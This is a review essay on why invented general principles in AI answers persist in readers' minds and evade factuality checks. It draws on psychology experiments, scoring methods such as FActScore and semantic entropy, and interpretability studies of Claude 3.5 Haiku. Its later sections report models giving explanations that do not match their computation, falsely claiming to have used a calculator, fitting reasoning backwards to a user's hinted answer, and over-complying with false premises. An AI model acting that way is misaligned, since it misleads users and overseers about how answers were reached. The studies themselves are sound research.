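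Another experiment showed that students did not keep using the claim about the closet merely because they remembered it. When students read that the paint and gas were in a shop across the street, 80% could recall them later, but the group made an average of only 1.13 inferences from them, compared with 3.40 for students who had read about the closet and then the correction. The claim kept its influence because it explained the fire, including explosions and toxic smoke that the students could not otherwise account for.

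Correcting the claim early doesn't seem to help. Johnson and Seifert (1994) found that students who read the correction immediately made as many inferences from the false claim as those who read it later. According to *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010), people relied less on retracted information if they were warned in detail beforehand that it could keep influencing them, but they still relied on it to some extent.

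The claim "the closet contained paint and gas" is isolated by the definitions used here, since it implies nothing about other closets. So the continued influence effect is evidence that explanatory claims are hard to correct, whether or not they are general. Readers may hold on to a false fact that explains something they care about for as long as they would a false principle.

A correction should replace a false explanation, not merely deny it. A reader who believes that summer comes when the Earth is nearest the Sun needs to hear about the tilt of the Earth's axis. A reader who believes rule B can learn to multiply the tens digit by three before adding the units digit. But if a model invents the rule that any heat-setting glue stays strong when cold, the only true replacement may be advice to check the instructions for each glue, which is a poor substitute for a rule that seemed to cover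 every case.

### What has to change

In a 2008 chapter on conceptual change, the educational psychologist Michelene Chi argued that wrong ideas come in three sizes, and that each needs a different kind of correction.

The smallest kind of misconception is a false belief, such as the idea that the heart puts oxygen into the blood. A teacher can contradict it directly by saying that the lungs do this. A flawed mental model is a set of connected beliefs that leads a pupil to answer new questions consistently but wrongly. Some pupils think, for example, that blood travels from the heart to the body and straight back in a single loop. A pupil may keep this model after one belief is corrected, but the model can change if the pupil accepts enough corrections.

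The hardest errors to correct are category mistakes, in which a person thinks of something as the wrong kind of thing. Many pupils, for example, think of electric current as a substance that a battery stores and a bulb uses up. Contradicting their individual statements helps little, because they interpret each correction as another fact about the substance. They first have to learn about a different category, which may be new to them.

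This scheme does not match the division between facts and principles. The rule about glue is general, but it is a single sentence, and Chi would probably class it as a false belief that plain contradiction could remove. Generality alone doesn't make an idea hard to give up. An explanatory framework with its own terms and examples is closer to a flawed mental model, because each part gives the reader a reason to keep the others. Chronoarithmics, the theory that Allan Brooks developed with ChatGPT, arguably also contained a category mistake, because it treated numbers as things that emerge over time. Pointing out an error in one calculation would therefore not have challenged the main idea.

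People can also accept corrections to particular answers without getting better at judging new cases. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), conversations with a chatbot corrected people's beliefs about particular pieces of misinformation, but over four weeks their accuracy on new items declined when they worked alone. Growing reliance on the chatbot may account for some of the decline. Likewise, telling someone who believes rule B that 91 is divisible by 7, and then that 98 is, would be a slow way to correct the rule.

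None of these experiments measured whether people, after learning that a principle is false, also undo what they did because of it. Someone who mended a freezer shelf with the wrong glue, for example, has to remember why they chose that glue to realize that the correction affects the repair.

### Coherent theories or loose pieces

Chi assumes that wrong ideas form coherent mental models. Researchers who study how children learn science have argued since the 1980s about whether wrong ideas are coherent, and the answer affects how far one would expect a false principle to spread.

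Stella Vosniadou thinks children build fairly coherent theories from a few basic assumptions. In a 1992 study, she and William Brewer asked 60 American schoolchildren about the shape of the Earth. Most answered as if they each had one particular model in mind. Some seemed to picture a hollow ball with people living on flat ground inside it, which combines what adults had told them with their own impression that the ground is flat and unsupported things fall. If Vosniadou is right, a child's wrong answers come from a common source, and a teacher who identifies the assumption behind them can correct many at once.

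Andrea diSessa thinks that people's untaught physics consists of many small intuitions, and that different questions bring out different ones. An example is "closer means stronger", which is true of fires, lamps and loud noises. The physics educator David Hammer has used it to explain the common mistake that the Earth is nearest the Sun in summer. On this view, many people who say this have no theory of the seasons and make up the answer when asked, using an intuition that works well elsewhere.

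The evidence is mixed and depends partly on method. Other researchers found much less consistency when they let children choose among pictures or models of the Earth instead of asking open questions. Vosniadou and her colleagues replied that offering the correct answer as an option hides what children would have said unprompted. Results for the concept of force also differed. Christos Ioannides and Vosniadou reported in 2002 that most of the Greek children they interviewed used the concept consistently, but two years later diSessa and his colleagues found far less consistency among American pupils.

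If Vosniadou is right, a reader who fits an invented principle into an existing theory will apply it widely and defend it, whereas if diSessa is right, they will apply it only in some cases. Someone might use the distance to the Sun to explain why July is hot in Madrid but never think of it when planning a trip to Sydney, so the principle would cause fewer errors than its wording implies. Correction would still be unreliable. The person could accept that the Earth is nearest the Sun in January and give the old answer again a year later, because they still have the idea that "closer means stronger", which is mostly useful.

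Both kinds of misconception in children come from years of everyday experience, so a principle that someone read in a chatbot's answer yesterday is probably less firmly held. But it comes as a complete sentence, so the reader doesn't have to put it together again for each case. It should last longest where it agrees with an intuition the reader already had, as the claim about summer does.

### What follows for premises 1 and 3

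Premise 1, that a false principle gives people false beliefs about new cases, has reasonable support. The firefighter students applied an invented link to trainees they had never read about, and the tissue experiments show errors spreading from an AI's advice. But the students had found the link themselves, and the AI had stated no principle. Participants also answered direct questions about each new case, whereas in ordinary life a reader has to notice that the principle applies. People often fail to notice this even with principles they have studied.

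Premise 3's claim about correction is plausible for a principle that explains something, but weak for one that is merely general. The paint and gas stayed influential because they offered an explanation, and the firefighter students' predictions still differed after the correction because the students had written explanations. Reading a model's explanation takes less effort than writing one, so it may have a less lasting effect. A long conversation in which the user helps develop the idea, as Brooks did, is closer to what the students did.

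Whether the principle does clearly more damage than the bare fact could depend on how well correction works. In the earlier formula, the number of false beliefs per reader is *p*(1 + *ne*), with *p* = 0.4 and *e* = 0.2 in the made-up example. Suppose a reader would apply the principle to ten cases, and a correction arrives after two. If the correction works completely, *n* is 2 and the principle produces 0.56 false beliefs, slightly fewer than the 0.6 from the bare fact. If the reader goes on using the principle at three-quarters of the previous rate, as the students who wrote explanations roughly did with the new trainees, *n* is 8 and the total is 1.04. At 15% of the previous rate, the total is about 0.66.

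The proposed experiment on glue could measure this in readers of AI answers. After participants had judged the first glue, the researchers would tell everyone that it fails in the cold and that the sentence supporting the answer was invented. A week later they would ask about a different glue that also sets by heating. If participants who had read the general principle were still more likely to trust the new glue than those who had read about the manufacturer's test, they would have applied the principle to a new case and kept it after correction. Giving half of the participants a true explanation of why the first glue failed would show whether having a replacement helps people give up the false principle.

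## How such errors are counted and detected

The argument that frameworks are worse also depends on the assumption that false principles are harder to detect than wrong facts. Researchers' methods are part of the difficulty. The usual way of scoring long answers gives a false principle the same weight as a wrong date. Another popular method detects made-up answers by their inconsistency, so it misses a false principle that a model repeats every time.

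### Scoring by separate claims

In 2023 Sewon Min and colleagues introduced FActScore, which measures how much of a text is accurate. A language model splits the text into short claims, each containing one piece of information. A model then checks every claim against a source such as Wikipedia, and the score is the fraction of claims the source supports. *It's All Training* (2026), which describes a way to train models on synthetic text, asked models about 500 topics and scored their answers this way. Most answers contained between 5 and 25 claims.

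Min and colleagues designed FActScore for biographies. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) describes two of its successors, which still judge claims one at a time. SAFE covers other subjects and discards claims that are irrelevant to the question, but critics found that this step also removed many claims worth checking. VeriScore keeps only verifiable claims.

Suppose a model makes ten claims about summer in Madrid, and nine of them are true. The false claim might be a wrong date for the city's hottest day, or it might be that summer comes when the Earth is nearest the Sun. The answer scores 90% either way. The claim about the Sun also implies that Sydney has summer at the same time as Madrid, which is false, but the score doesn't count this error because the answer never mentions Sydney.

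An explained error can score higher than a bare one. Suppose a model's answer contains only the claim that 91 is not divisible by 7. That claim is false, so the answer scores 0%. Now suppose the answer also includes rule B, the false digit test, and supports it with eight true claims: the digits of 91 sum to 10, 10 is not a multiple of 7, digit sums work for 3 and for 9, 70 and 77 are divisible by 7, and their digit sums are 7 and 14. Only the rule and the verdict are false, so the answer scores 80%, although it leaves the reader worse off than the bare error did.

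The labels that checkers use can also hide an invented principle. *It's All Training* sorts claims into supported, contradicted and inconclusive. *Beyond Precision* (2026) proposes a newer measure with similar labels and also reports the share of claims that the evidence contradicts. A wrong date usually contradicts some reference work. An invented principle probably contradicts nothing in print, because nobody has written about it, so a checker would tend to label it inconclusive. That label would lower the share of supported claims without raising the share of contradicted ones.

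### Giving more weight to important claims

One remedy is to count the claims that matter most. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025), Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 6,733 questions and then falsify the most important piece of information in each answer while changing as little else as possible. In an answer about the Apache leader Geronimo, for example, GPT-4o changed "Apache" to "Sioux" in the first sentence.

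For questions with a single right answer, altering the answers lowered the average FActScore only from 82.6% to 76.6%. When Wanner and colleagues had a model label each claim by its importance to the question and scored only the vital ones, the score fell from 72.8% to 48.7%. They also counted how many answers contained at least one unsupported vital claim, and the proportion rose from 45% to 90%. This test is sensitive, but it also flagged nearly half of the unaltered answers. Some of those must have contained real errors, while others may have contained true claims that were missing from the reference documents.

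Scoring only vital claims would fix the example about 91, since the rule and the verdict are both central to the question. It works less well when the principle is an aside. In an answer about when to visit Madrid, the best month is vital, but the reason for the seasons is background. A claim's importance to one question is a poor predictor of how many others it will lead the reader to answer wrongly.

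*Beyond Precision* also measures recall, or how many of the facts that belong in a good answer are there. If the expected facts include the tilt of the Earth's axis, an answer that attributes the seasons to the Earth's distance from the Sun would lose points for omitting the tilt, but so would an answer that gave no explanation.

A simple improvement would be to report general claims separately. A checker could mark each claim that covers cases outside the answer and test it on several of those cases. Both versions of the Madrid answer would still score 90%, but the report would also list the false general claim in one of them. The checker would need to choose the cases carefully, because rule B is right often enough to pass a test on a few random numbers.

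### True claims with false connections

Splitting an answer into claims can also remove the connections between them, which make up most of an explanation. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) shows that a paragraph can be false even if every claim in it has support. Asked for a biography of Dick Hanley, Llama-13b-chat wrote that he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth date belongs to a swimmer and the death date to an American football figure of the same name. Wikipedia supports both dates, so the biography's FActScore is 100%.

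Chiang and Lee collected 500 names, each shared by several people, and proposed a stricter score. It groups the claims that a reader would take to be about one person, finds the real person who fits them best, and checks the whole group against that person's Wikipedia page. When human annotators applied both methods, the average score fell from 94.8% to 78.4% for Llama-13b-chat and from 91.9% to 83.2% for Tulu, which reversed their ranking. Both models date from 2023, but the flaw doesn't depend on the model because it lies in how the original score is calculated.

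They acknowledge that their score still misses false explanations. Their example is a sentence saying that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, but the second doesn't explain the first. Neither their method nor earlier ones checked such links.

For *VeriFact*, a later method, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had four people examine 451 claims that SAFE had extracted from two models' answers. About 13% of the claims were incomplete, and half of those had lost a condition. For example, one model wrote that the price of gold could fall by 20% to 50% if people stopped wanting gold jewellery, but the extracted claim omitted the condition about jewellery. Dropping a condition makes a claim broader, so the checking process can introduce an overgeneralisation and then count it as the model's error.

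SAFE also missed an average of 1.24 links of time, cause or condition per answer, while extracting 24.5 claims. VeriFact uses three language models to look for such gaps and then writes the missing claims, which reduced the number of missing links by 37%. Checkers can therefore test some of the causal claims in an answer, but they still miss many. Even a complete list of links would not show how much of an answer depends on a false one. "The bolts failed because frost draws carbon out of steel" would count as one false link, however much of the answer depended on it.

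### Semantic entropy

The methods above need a source to check against. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues proposed a method that needs only the model. It relies on the idea that a model making something up will often make up something different when asked again.

The researchers ask a model the same question ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words. They then group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" form one group. Then they compute the entropy, which measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups. In the simpler version, the entropy is minus the sum of *p* log *p* over all the groups, where *p* is the share of answers in a group and log is the natural logarithm. The fuller version weights the groups by the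 model's own probabilities and performs about equally well.

| Ten sampled answers | Calculation | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Five different dates, twice each | −5 × (0.2 × log 0.2) | 1.61 |
| One date seven times, another three times | −(0.7 × log 0.7 + 0.3 × log 0.3) | 0.61 |
| One false principle ten times | −(1 × log 1) | 0 |
| One true principle ten times | −(1 × log 1) | 0 |

By the same calculation, the three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai would score 1.10, the highest possible score for three answers.

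Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on general knowledge, biology and arithmetic questions with models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. A randomly chosen wrong answer had higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one about 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With entropy based on exact wording, the figure was only 69%, because that measure counts two phrasings of the same answer as disagreement. Grouping by meaning can also cause false alarms, as when the method separated answers giving 1998 as the start of a television service from those giving 1 October 1998. Principles may be even harder to group, since "all such glues" and "most such glues" differ in scope, but the difference may matter little to someone mending a shelf.

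Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" only for wrong answers that change arbitrarily. Their definition excludes errors that a model makes consistently because it learned them from its training text, as well as systematic failures of reasoning or generalisation. A stable false principle is therefore not a confabulation, and their method gives it the same score as a true one. They acknowledge that the method doesn't help when a model is systematically wrong, and argue that errors with such different causes should not share one name.

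Researchers might still detect an improvised principle if they compared the model's reasons as well as its verdicts. Suppose a model says ten times that 91 is not divisible by 7 and supports this with five different rules, each used twice. The entropy is 0 for the verdicts and 1.61 for the reasons. For long texts, Farquhar and colleagues already split the text into claims, write questions that each claim would answer, and have the model answer them afresh. Researchers could test a stated rule in the same way by asking "What is the test for divisibility by 7?" instead of asking about 91. How often this would work depends on how often models vary their invented rules, which nobody seems to have measured.

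Newer methods rely on similar comparisons. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* measures the spread of meanings in another way, and still describes confabulations as answers that are arbitrary or inconsistent with each other. One part of *SelfCheck-Eval* counts the words in several sampled answers and flags an answer if its words are unusual among them. If a model keeps repeating a false principle, the principle's words will be common in the samples and look normal.

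Kim and colleagues tested seven uncertainty-based detectors on trivia questions. They use the term "confabulation" only for persistent errors, as opposed to those that rewording could correct. When the models could say "I don't know", the detectors missed an average of 50% of persistent errors and 36% of correctable ones, though results varied widely between detectors. The detectors gave the highest average score for likely hallucination to answers in which the model openly expressed doubt, where detection is least needed. Methods that used the model's internal activity did better on persistent errors than those that used only its words.

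### Nonsense questions

BullshitBench tests whether a model objects to a question that makes no sense. Its creator, Peter Gostev, wrote 100 such questions for the second version, all using real technical vocabulary. According to his project page (petergpt, *BullshitBench v2*), 40 are about software and 15 each are about finance, law, medicine and physics. The questions use 13 techniques, including asking about a plausible framework that doesn't exist and applying a real mechanism where it doesn't belong.

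Three language models grade each answer as clear pushback, partial challenge or accepted nonsense. According to Arena, a company that compares AI models, the three grades match about 80% of the time. Arena reports that, across an early set of 88 configurations (each a model with a particular reasoning setting), the share of answers graded as clear pushback ranged from 2% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, Qwen 3.5 reached 78%, and the best results from OpenAI and Google were both 48%.

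By May 2026 the project page listed 156 configurations. The newest was a chat version of GPT-5.5, which clearly rejected 34 questions, partly challenged 39 and accepted 27. GPT-5.4 had clearly rejected more. AI companies have released several newer models since then.

More reasoning didn't reliably help. Ashita Orbis, in a critique also titled *BullshitBench v2*, reanalysed 8,000 published answers. In 25 comparisons of one model at different reasoning levels, more reasoning raised the score 8 times and lowered it 11 times. Arena suggests that training models to reason teaches them to solve whatever problem they get, so they use the extra reasoning to produce an answer instead of checking whether the question makes sense. Orbis's explanation is that reasoning tended to make answers from companies other than Anthropic longer, and the grading rules penalise responses that raise a doubt but still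 answer at length.

The critique found clear signs of doubt in about 6% of the answers graded as accepting nonsense. When asked about "Fiduciary Intensity", Gemini 2.0 Flash noted that this was not a standard legal term, then defined it and built a scoring system around the definition. Ashita Orbis considers it misleading to say that such a model failed to detect the nonsense, but accepts that the grading is defensible from the user's point of view. A user who receives a working scoring system will probably use it despite the model's initial caveat.

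That answer is close to an explanatory framework, but the user supplied the name. BullshitBench measures whether a model accepts a false premise, not whether it invents a principle when nobody has suggested one. A model could reject all 100 questions and still give rule B in reply to an honest question about 91. Because every question in the benchmark is nonsense, a model that objected to everything would also get a perfect score.

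A checker that looks for false statements can miss a false premise that nobody has stated. *XYBench* (2026) tests mistaken assumptions about which method will achieve a goal. For instance, a user who wants to know a file's type might ask how to extract the last three characters of its name. Every sentence in a helpful reply could be true, but the method would fail on a file ending in "jpeg". It relies on the false principle that all file extensions have three letters, which neither the user nor the model has stated.

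### Are general claims easier to refute?

Readers can test a principle by working out what it implies about a new case and checking that case, which none of these measures does. Popper argued that one counterexample refutes a general claim, which suggests that false principles should be easier to catch this way than false facts. Whether they are depends on what the reader knows or can find out.

Suppose a principle is wrong about a share *e* of cases, and a reader compares it with *k* randomly selected cases whose answers they know. The chance of finding at least one error is 1 − (1 − *e*)<sup>*k*</sup>. If *e* is 0.2, close to rule B's error rate, the chance is 20% for one case, 67% for five and 89% for ten. A wrong date gives the reader only one thing to recognise. The objection is therefore right for a reader who knows the subject well and actually makes the comparison.

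Choosing the cases well matters more than checking many. Rule B wrongly rejects 11 of the 14 multiples of 7 below 100, so testing it on one multiple the reader already knows, such as 14 or 21, exposes the error nearly 80% of the time. Starting from the rule and looking for numbers that fit it is less useful, because 7, 70 and 77 come to mind easily and seem to confirm it. It also helps to pick a case unlike the model's example, such as a city in the southern hemisphere when the example was Madrid.

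A reader who doesn't know whether an invented rule holds in a particular case may be able to look that case up, even if nobody has written about the rule itself. For example, no website rebuts the invented rule that any glue that sets by heating stays strong when cold, but a manufacturer may publish the lowest temperature at which its glue holds. One heat-setting glue that fails in the cold is enough to refute the rule. This kind of check takes more effort than looking up a date, since the reader has to think of the case first.

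The objection fails for readers who can neither judge the cases nor look them up. If a model invents a legal doctrine that tenants become part-owners of a flat by repainting it, a counterexample would be a court ruling against such a tenant. A reader may need a lawyer to find one, and there may be no such ruling because no tenant has tried the argument. In the formula, *k* is then 0, and so is the chance of catching the error. A reader with no legal training could more easily catch a wrong date in the same answer by looking it up.

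Trying a principle out does not always show whether it is correct. Chacón Sartori uses the term "observability gap" for the difference between the causal information someone needs and what they can observe. The gap is 0 when the observations reveal the causes completely and 1 when they reveal nothing about them. In his compiler experiment, where the gap was large, a user who saw the program run faster could easily have taken the speedup as confirmation of a wrong explanation. Success is better evidence for a principle when rival principles would not have predicted it.

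### Asking for the source and asking again

A reader who can't test any cases can still check where the rule comes from. The source should state the rule itself and apply it as broadly as the model does, since a study of one glue doesn't support a claim about all glues. The reader has to open the source, because models also invent references. For a claimed legal doctrine, this means reading the part of the judgment that is supposed to contain it. If neither the model nor a search produces a source, the model may still be right, but the reader's only reason to believe the rule is that the model stated it.

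Another check is to ask the question again without the premise. Madiraju (2026) tested four fairly small models in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* and found that the wording can matter a great deal. Asked how many settlements the Normans controlled, a model replied that the passage did not give the number. But when the question, asked about the same passage, stated that there were 12 settlements of 400 people and asked for the total population, the model answered 4,800.

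Across Madiraju's tests, models flagged an unsupported premise 8 to 30 percentage points less often when they could use it in a calculation. On a set of school mathematics problems, they were 1.5 to 2.3 times as likely to commit to an answer. Some models noted the lack of financial information when an unsupported price was irrelevant to the problem, but used a made-up price for the same item without comment when the calculation needed one. Madiraju accepts that some of this may be reasonable, because a person who says "given that" may just want to know what follows. The instructions never told the models to reject such premises.

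The small Italian model that Davide and Collovà tested also made most of its errors when a question assumed something false. It correctly answered all 20 comparison questions with true premises, so its failures were not due to a general inability to answer.

A reader should therefore ask whether a principle is true before asking anything that relies on it. "Why does heat-setting glue stay strong in the cold?" assumes the rule, while "Does heat-setting glue become stronger, weaker or neither in the cold?" leaves the answer open. It is best to ask in a new conversation, because the model can also treat its earlier replies as premises. The reader can also ask about some of the new cases there. If an answer conflicts with the stated rule, at least one of the two is wrong.

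Agreement among a model's answers is weaker evidence that they are correct than a check against an outside source. Neutral wording can remove an error that the question caused, but not one that the model makes regardless of wording. If a model gives the same rule about glue in five new conversations, the rule may be well established, or the model may be repeating the same error. The manufacturer's data for one glue would be more informative than a sixth conversation.

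## What interpretability tools have traced

If a model states the same invented rule in every conversation, readers cannot tell from its answers that the rule is invented. Researchers who can see the model's internal activity can look for signs there. The studies described here mostly traced single facts and models' explanations of their own answers. The closest any of them came to tracing an invented general principle was one sentence about telling tales, written by a small model.

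### Following one answer step by step

A language model does much of its computation in simple units called neurons, each of which outputs a number. Most neurons respond to many unrelated things, probably because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for getting around this problem.

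Researchers first train a second network to reproduce the output of a language model's neurons with a much larger set of units, called features. The training penalises the network for using many features at once, so only about a hundred are active at each token. Many features respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, they used up to 30 million features.

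The researchers then replace the neurons with the features, which gives a "replacement model" that only approximates the original. In a test on a smaller model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on about half of the prompts, with the easiest prompts excluded. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore add correction terms that make the two outputs identical. They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine the earlier tokens that the model draws on at each position.

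Next they draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features affect which others on that one prompt. The strength of each arrow is the activity of the first feature multiplied by a weight. For example, a feature with an activity of 4 and a weight of 0.5 adds 2 to the next feature's input. A negative weight reduces that input instead. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the parts that barely affect the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and other nodes, and the smaller graph explains about a fifth less of the behaviour.

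The last step is to change a feature in the original model and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts. Without this test, the graph would only be a hypothesis, because the replacement model could reach the same output through different steps. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, the answer became "Sacramento".

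The method gave Lindsey and colleagues a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. It also doesn't explain why the model attends to one earlier token rather than another. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) adds that a person needs a few hours to understand one graph, even for a prompt of only tens of words.

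### A familiar name and a false fact

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays. It apologised and said it could find no record of him. But when they gave it "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" as plain text to continue, outside the conversation format, it answered "Pickleball".

The graph suggests why the two replies differ. Features active in any conversation with a user switch on a group of "can't answer" features, so the model declines by default. If the question is about Michael Jordan, features that represent him activate "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" ones and let the model reply "Basketball". If the question is about Batkin, nothing suppresses the "can't answer" features, so the model declines.

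The results of the interventions mostly fit this account. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, Haiku named an apparently random sport, and sometimes chess. When they suppressed those features for Jordan, the model sometimes gave an uncertain reply such as "Hypothetical".

The same mechanism seems to explain an error that Haiku made without any interference. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. It declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. Several "known answer" features were weakly active for Karpathy, and suppressing them strongly enough made Haiku decline to name a paper by him too. The familiarity of Karpathy's name had apparently activated these features and kept Haiku from declining.

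This account is incomplete. To get these effects, the researchers had to change the features' activity far beyond its normal range, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan. But Ferrando and colleagues had already used a related method to find features for known and unknown names.

The behaviour of other models also fits. Jeripity Venkata had eight models rate their confidence from 1 to 5 on questions about famous and obscure subjects. They tended to give a 5 for famous subjects and a 3 for obscure ones. Among the obscure subjects, a model's confidence correlated only weakly (0.13) with whether it had known the fact beforehand. For GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama, confidence was more closely related to the subject's fame than to whether the model knew the fact.

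All these results concern single facts. They help explain why a model answers rather than declines, but they explain less about what it then makes up. Lindsey and colleagues regard the ImageNet paper as a reasonable guess for a model that associates Karpathy with the paper's field. A familiar subject, such as divisibility, might suppress the "can't answer" features in the same way and lead the model to state an invented rule, but Lindsey and colleagues traced only questions about people.

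### Neurons that predict wrong answers

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of error in individual neurons. They had six open models answer trivia questions and recorded how much each neuron contributed while the model wrote its answer. They then trained a simple classifier to tell wrong answers from right ones using as few neurons as possible. It needed between 0.001% and 0.035% of a model's neurons.

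On further trivia questions, these neurons identified right and wrong answers with 70% to 84% accuracy, compared with 56% to 68% for the same number of randomly chosen neurons. On questions about things that don't exist, such as a medicine called "volor pri octacap", their accuracy was 72% to 97% for five of the models. For Llama 3.1 8B it was 43%, which is lower than for the random neurons.

Gao and colleagues then multiplied the neurons' activity by factors from 0 to 3. Higher activity generally made the models more likely to accept a false premise, abandon a right answer when a user objected, and follow harmful instructions, though the increases were not always steady. The researchers conclude that the neurons reflect "over-compliance", a tendency to give users what they ask for at the expense of truth or safety. The neurons also predicted errors in versions of the models from before post-training,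 which fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that pretraining already produces such errors.

The classifier learned from single facts, but the interventions also applied to at least one general claim, the false premise that cats have feathers. Because users supplied the premises, the experiment shows models accepting a general falsehood but doesn't show them inventing one.

A later test supports the prediction more than it supports the idea of a special set of neurons. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in two models with 4 billion parameters, using only questions that a model got right in all ten attempts or wrong in all ten. In Gemma 3 4B, a handful of neurons could be used to tell a randomly chosen wrong case from a right one 81% of the time for trivia, 97% for biomedical questions and 63% for questions from web searches.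 Guessing would give 50%. Some of the wrong cases may be errors that the model repeats every time, which semantic entropy cannot detect.

But many other sets of neurons would probably have worked equally well. Of the 22 neurons selected for Gemma across the three collections of questions, 19 behaved very similarly to at least one neuron that the classifier had not selected. When the researchers repeated the selection on resampled data, the selected sets overlapped only moderately. No neuron appeared in the sets for all three collections.

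The interventions also had small, puzzling effects. Switching off nine neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, and doubling their activity lowered it to 49.0%. If the neurons simply caused wrong answers, switching them off should have raised accuracy. One possible explanation is that the grading counted refusals as wrong, so a model that became more cautious would have scored lower. Cavus and colleagues reasonably take the drop as confirmation that the neurons influence the output, but it does not show that they produce errors.

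A signal can predict an error without having any effect on it. Davide and Collovà trained a classifier on the internal activity of their Italian model to tell true statements from false ones, and it was right 77% of the time. They then examined 25 cases in which the model had repeated a falsehood from the question even though the right answer was detectable internally. Removing the classifier's signal restored the right answer in none of these cases, while removing the signal for the false answer's own word restored it in 11. If a question had presupposed that Sydney is Australia's capital, for example, the signal removed would be the one for "Sydney". The 11 restored answers show that the right answer was available, but perhaps little more, since a model prevented from outputting its most likely answer will often output the second most likely.

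### An explanation that does not match the calculation

Anthropic's researchers also traced how Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimates the sum by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gives a total near 92. Another group works out only the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

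When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for that conversation contained the same features as before and no sign of carrying. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned the two skills separately. It learned to explain addition from explanations that people wrote, but training rewarded it for correct sums whatever method produced them.

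This is an error in explaining how the model got its answer, like that of the shoppers who said they had chosen among identical stockings for their quality. It is not an invented principle, because carrying is a real method that always gives the right answer. Haiku's reply may not even be clearly false about the model, since "how did you get that?" can also be a request to show that the answer is right. Someone who remembers that 7 × 8 is 56 might answer it by adding up eight sevens.

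The features involved were more general than the explanation might suggest. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in lists of references. In one case, Haiku had to predict the publication year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 dates from 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding a 9 and a 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

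Haiku therefore applied a general procedure to new cases without ever stating it, and the general method it stated did not appear to be the one it used. This is direct evidence that a stated rule can be a poor guide to what a model will do, which experiments on models' answers could only suggest. But the procedure Haiku used was correct, and Lindsey and colleagues did not trace a case of a model following a false rule in the same way.

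### Working backwards from a hint

In the addition example, the model gave its explanation after the answer. A model can also write its reasoning first and still fit that reasoning to an answer it already has. Lindsey and colleagues compared an easy calculation with one Haiku could not do.

The easy problem required the square root of 0.64. Haiku's written steps included the square root of 64, and the graph contained features for that calculation. The hard problem required the cosine of 23,423. Without a hint, Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have, and the graph showed no calculation. The researchers call this "bullshitting" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speaking without regard for the truth. They add that the tool might have missed some computation.

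In another version of the hard problem, the user said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, which would give exactly 4 in the next step, multiplying by 5. In the graph, the model had in effect divided the 4 in the hint by the 5 in the problem to get 0.8. The real cosine is about 0.76 if the angle is in radians and 0.92 if it is in degrees.

Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved Haiku's response away from 0.8. On the hard problem, Haiku's reasoning consistently ended at whatever number the user suggested. On the easy problem, it always found that the square root of 64 is 8 and reached the right answer, despite some second-guessing.

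Zhang and colleagues concluded from the models' text alone that false factorisations arise because they fit a wrong first word. Here the graph shows that Haiku derived the false step from the answer it had to support. But the example is artificial, and the researchers had a good idea of what they would find. They also could not explain why Haiku used the hint, because the method does not trace the causes of attention.

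The written steps are the model's explanation of its own answer, and the false step is a single claim about one angle. Someone who believed it would be wrong about that angle's cosine but would not have learned a false rule about cosines in general.

### Answers that come before the reasoning

The cosine example is one case in one model. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for the same kind of behaviour in five small models: Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. The models answered yes-or-no questions in which they had to spot anachronisms (such as an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima), draw conclusions from a few logical premises, judge whether an action was socially acceptable, or say whether a sentence about sport was plausible.

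The prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded the model's internal activity at that colon, before the model had written any reasoning. They averaged the activity separately for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and those it went on to answer "no", then subtracted one average from the other. The difference was a direction in the model's activity, and they scored new questions by how closely the activity matched that direction.

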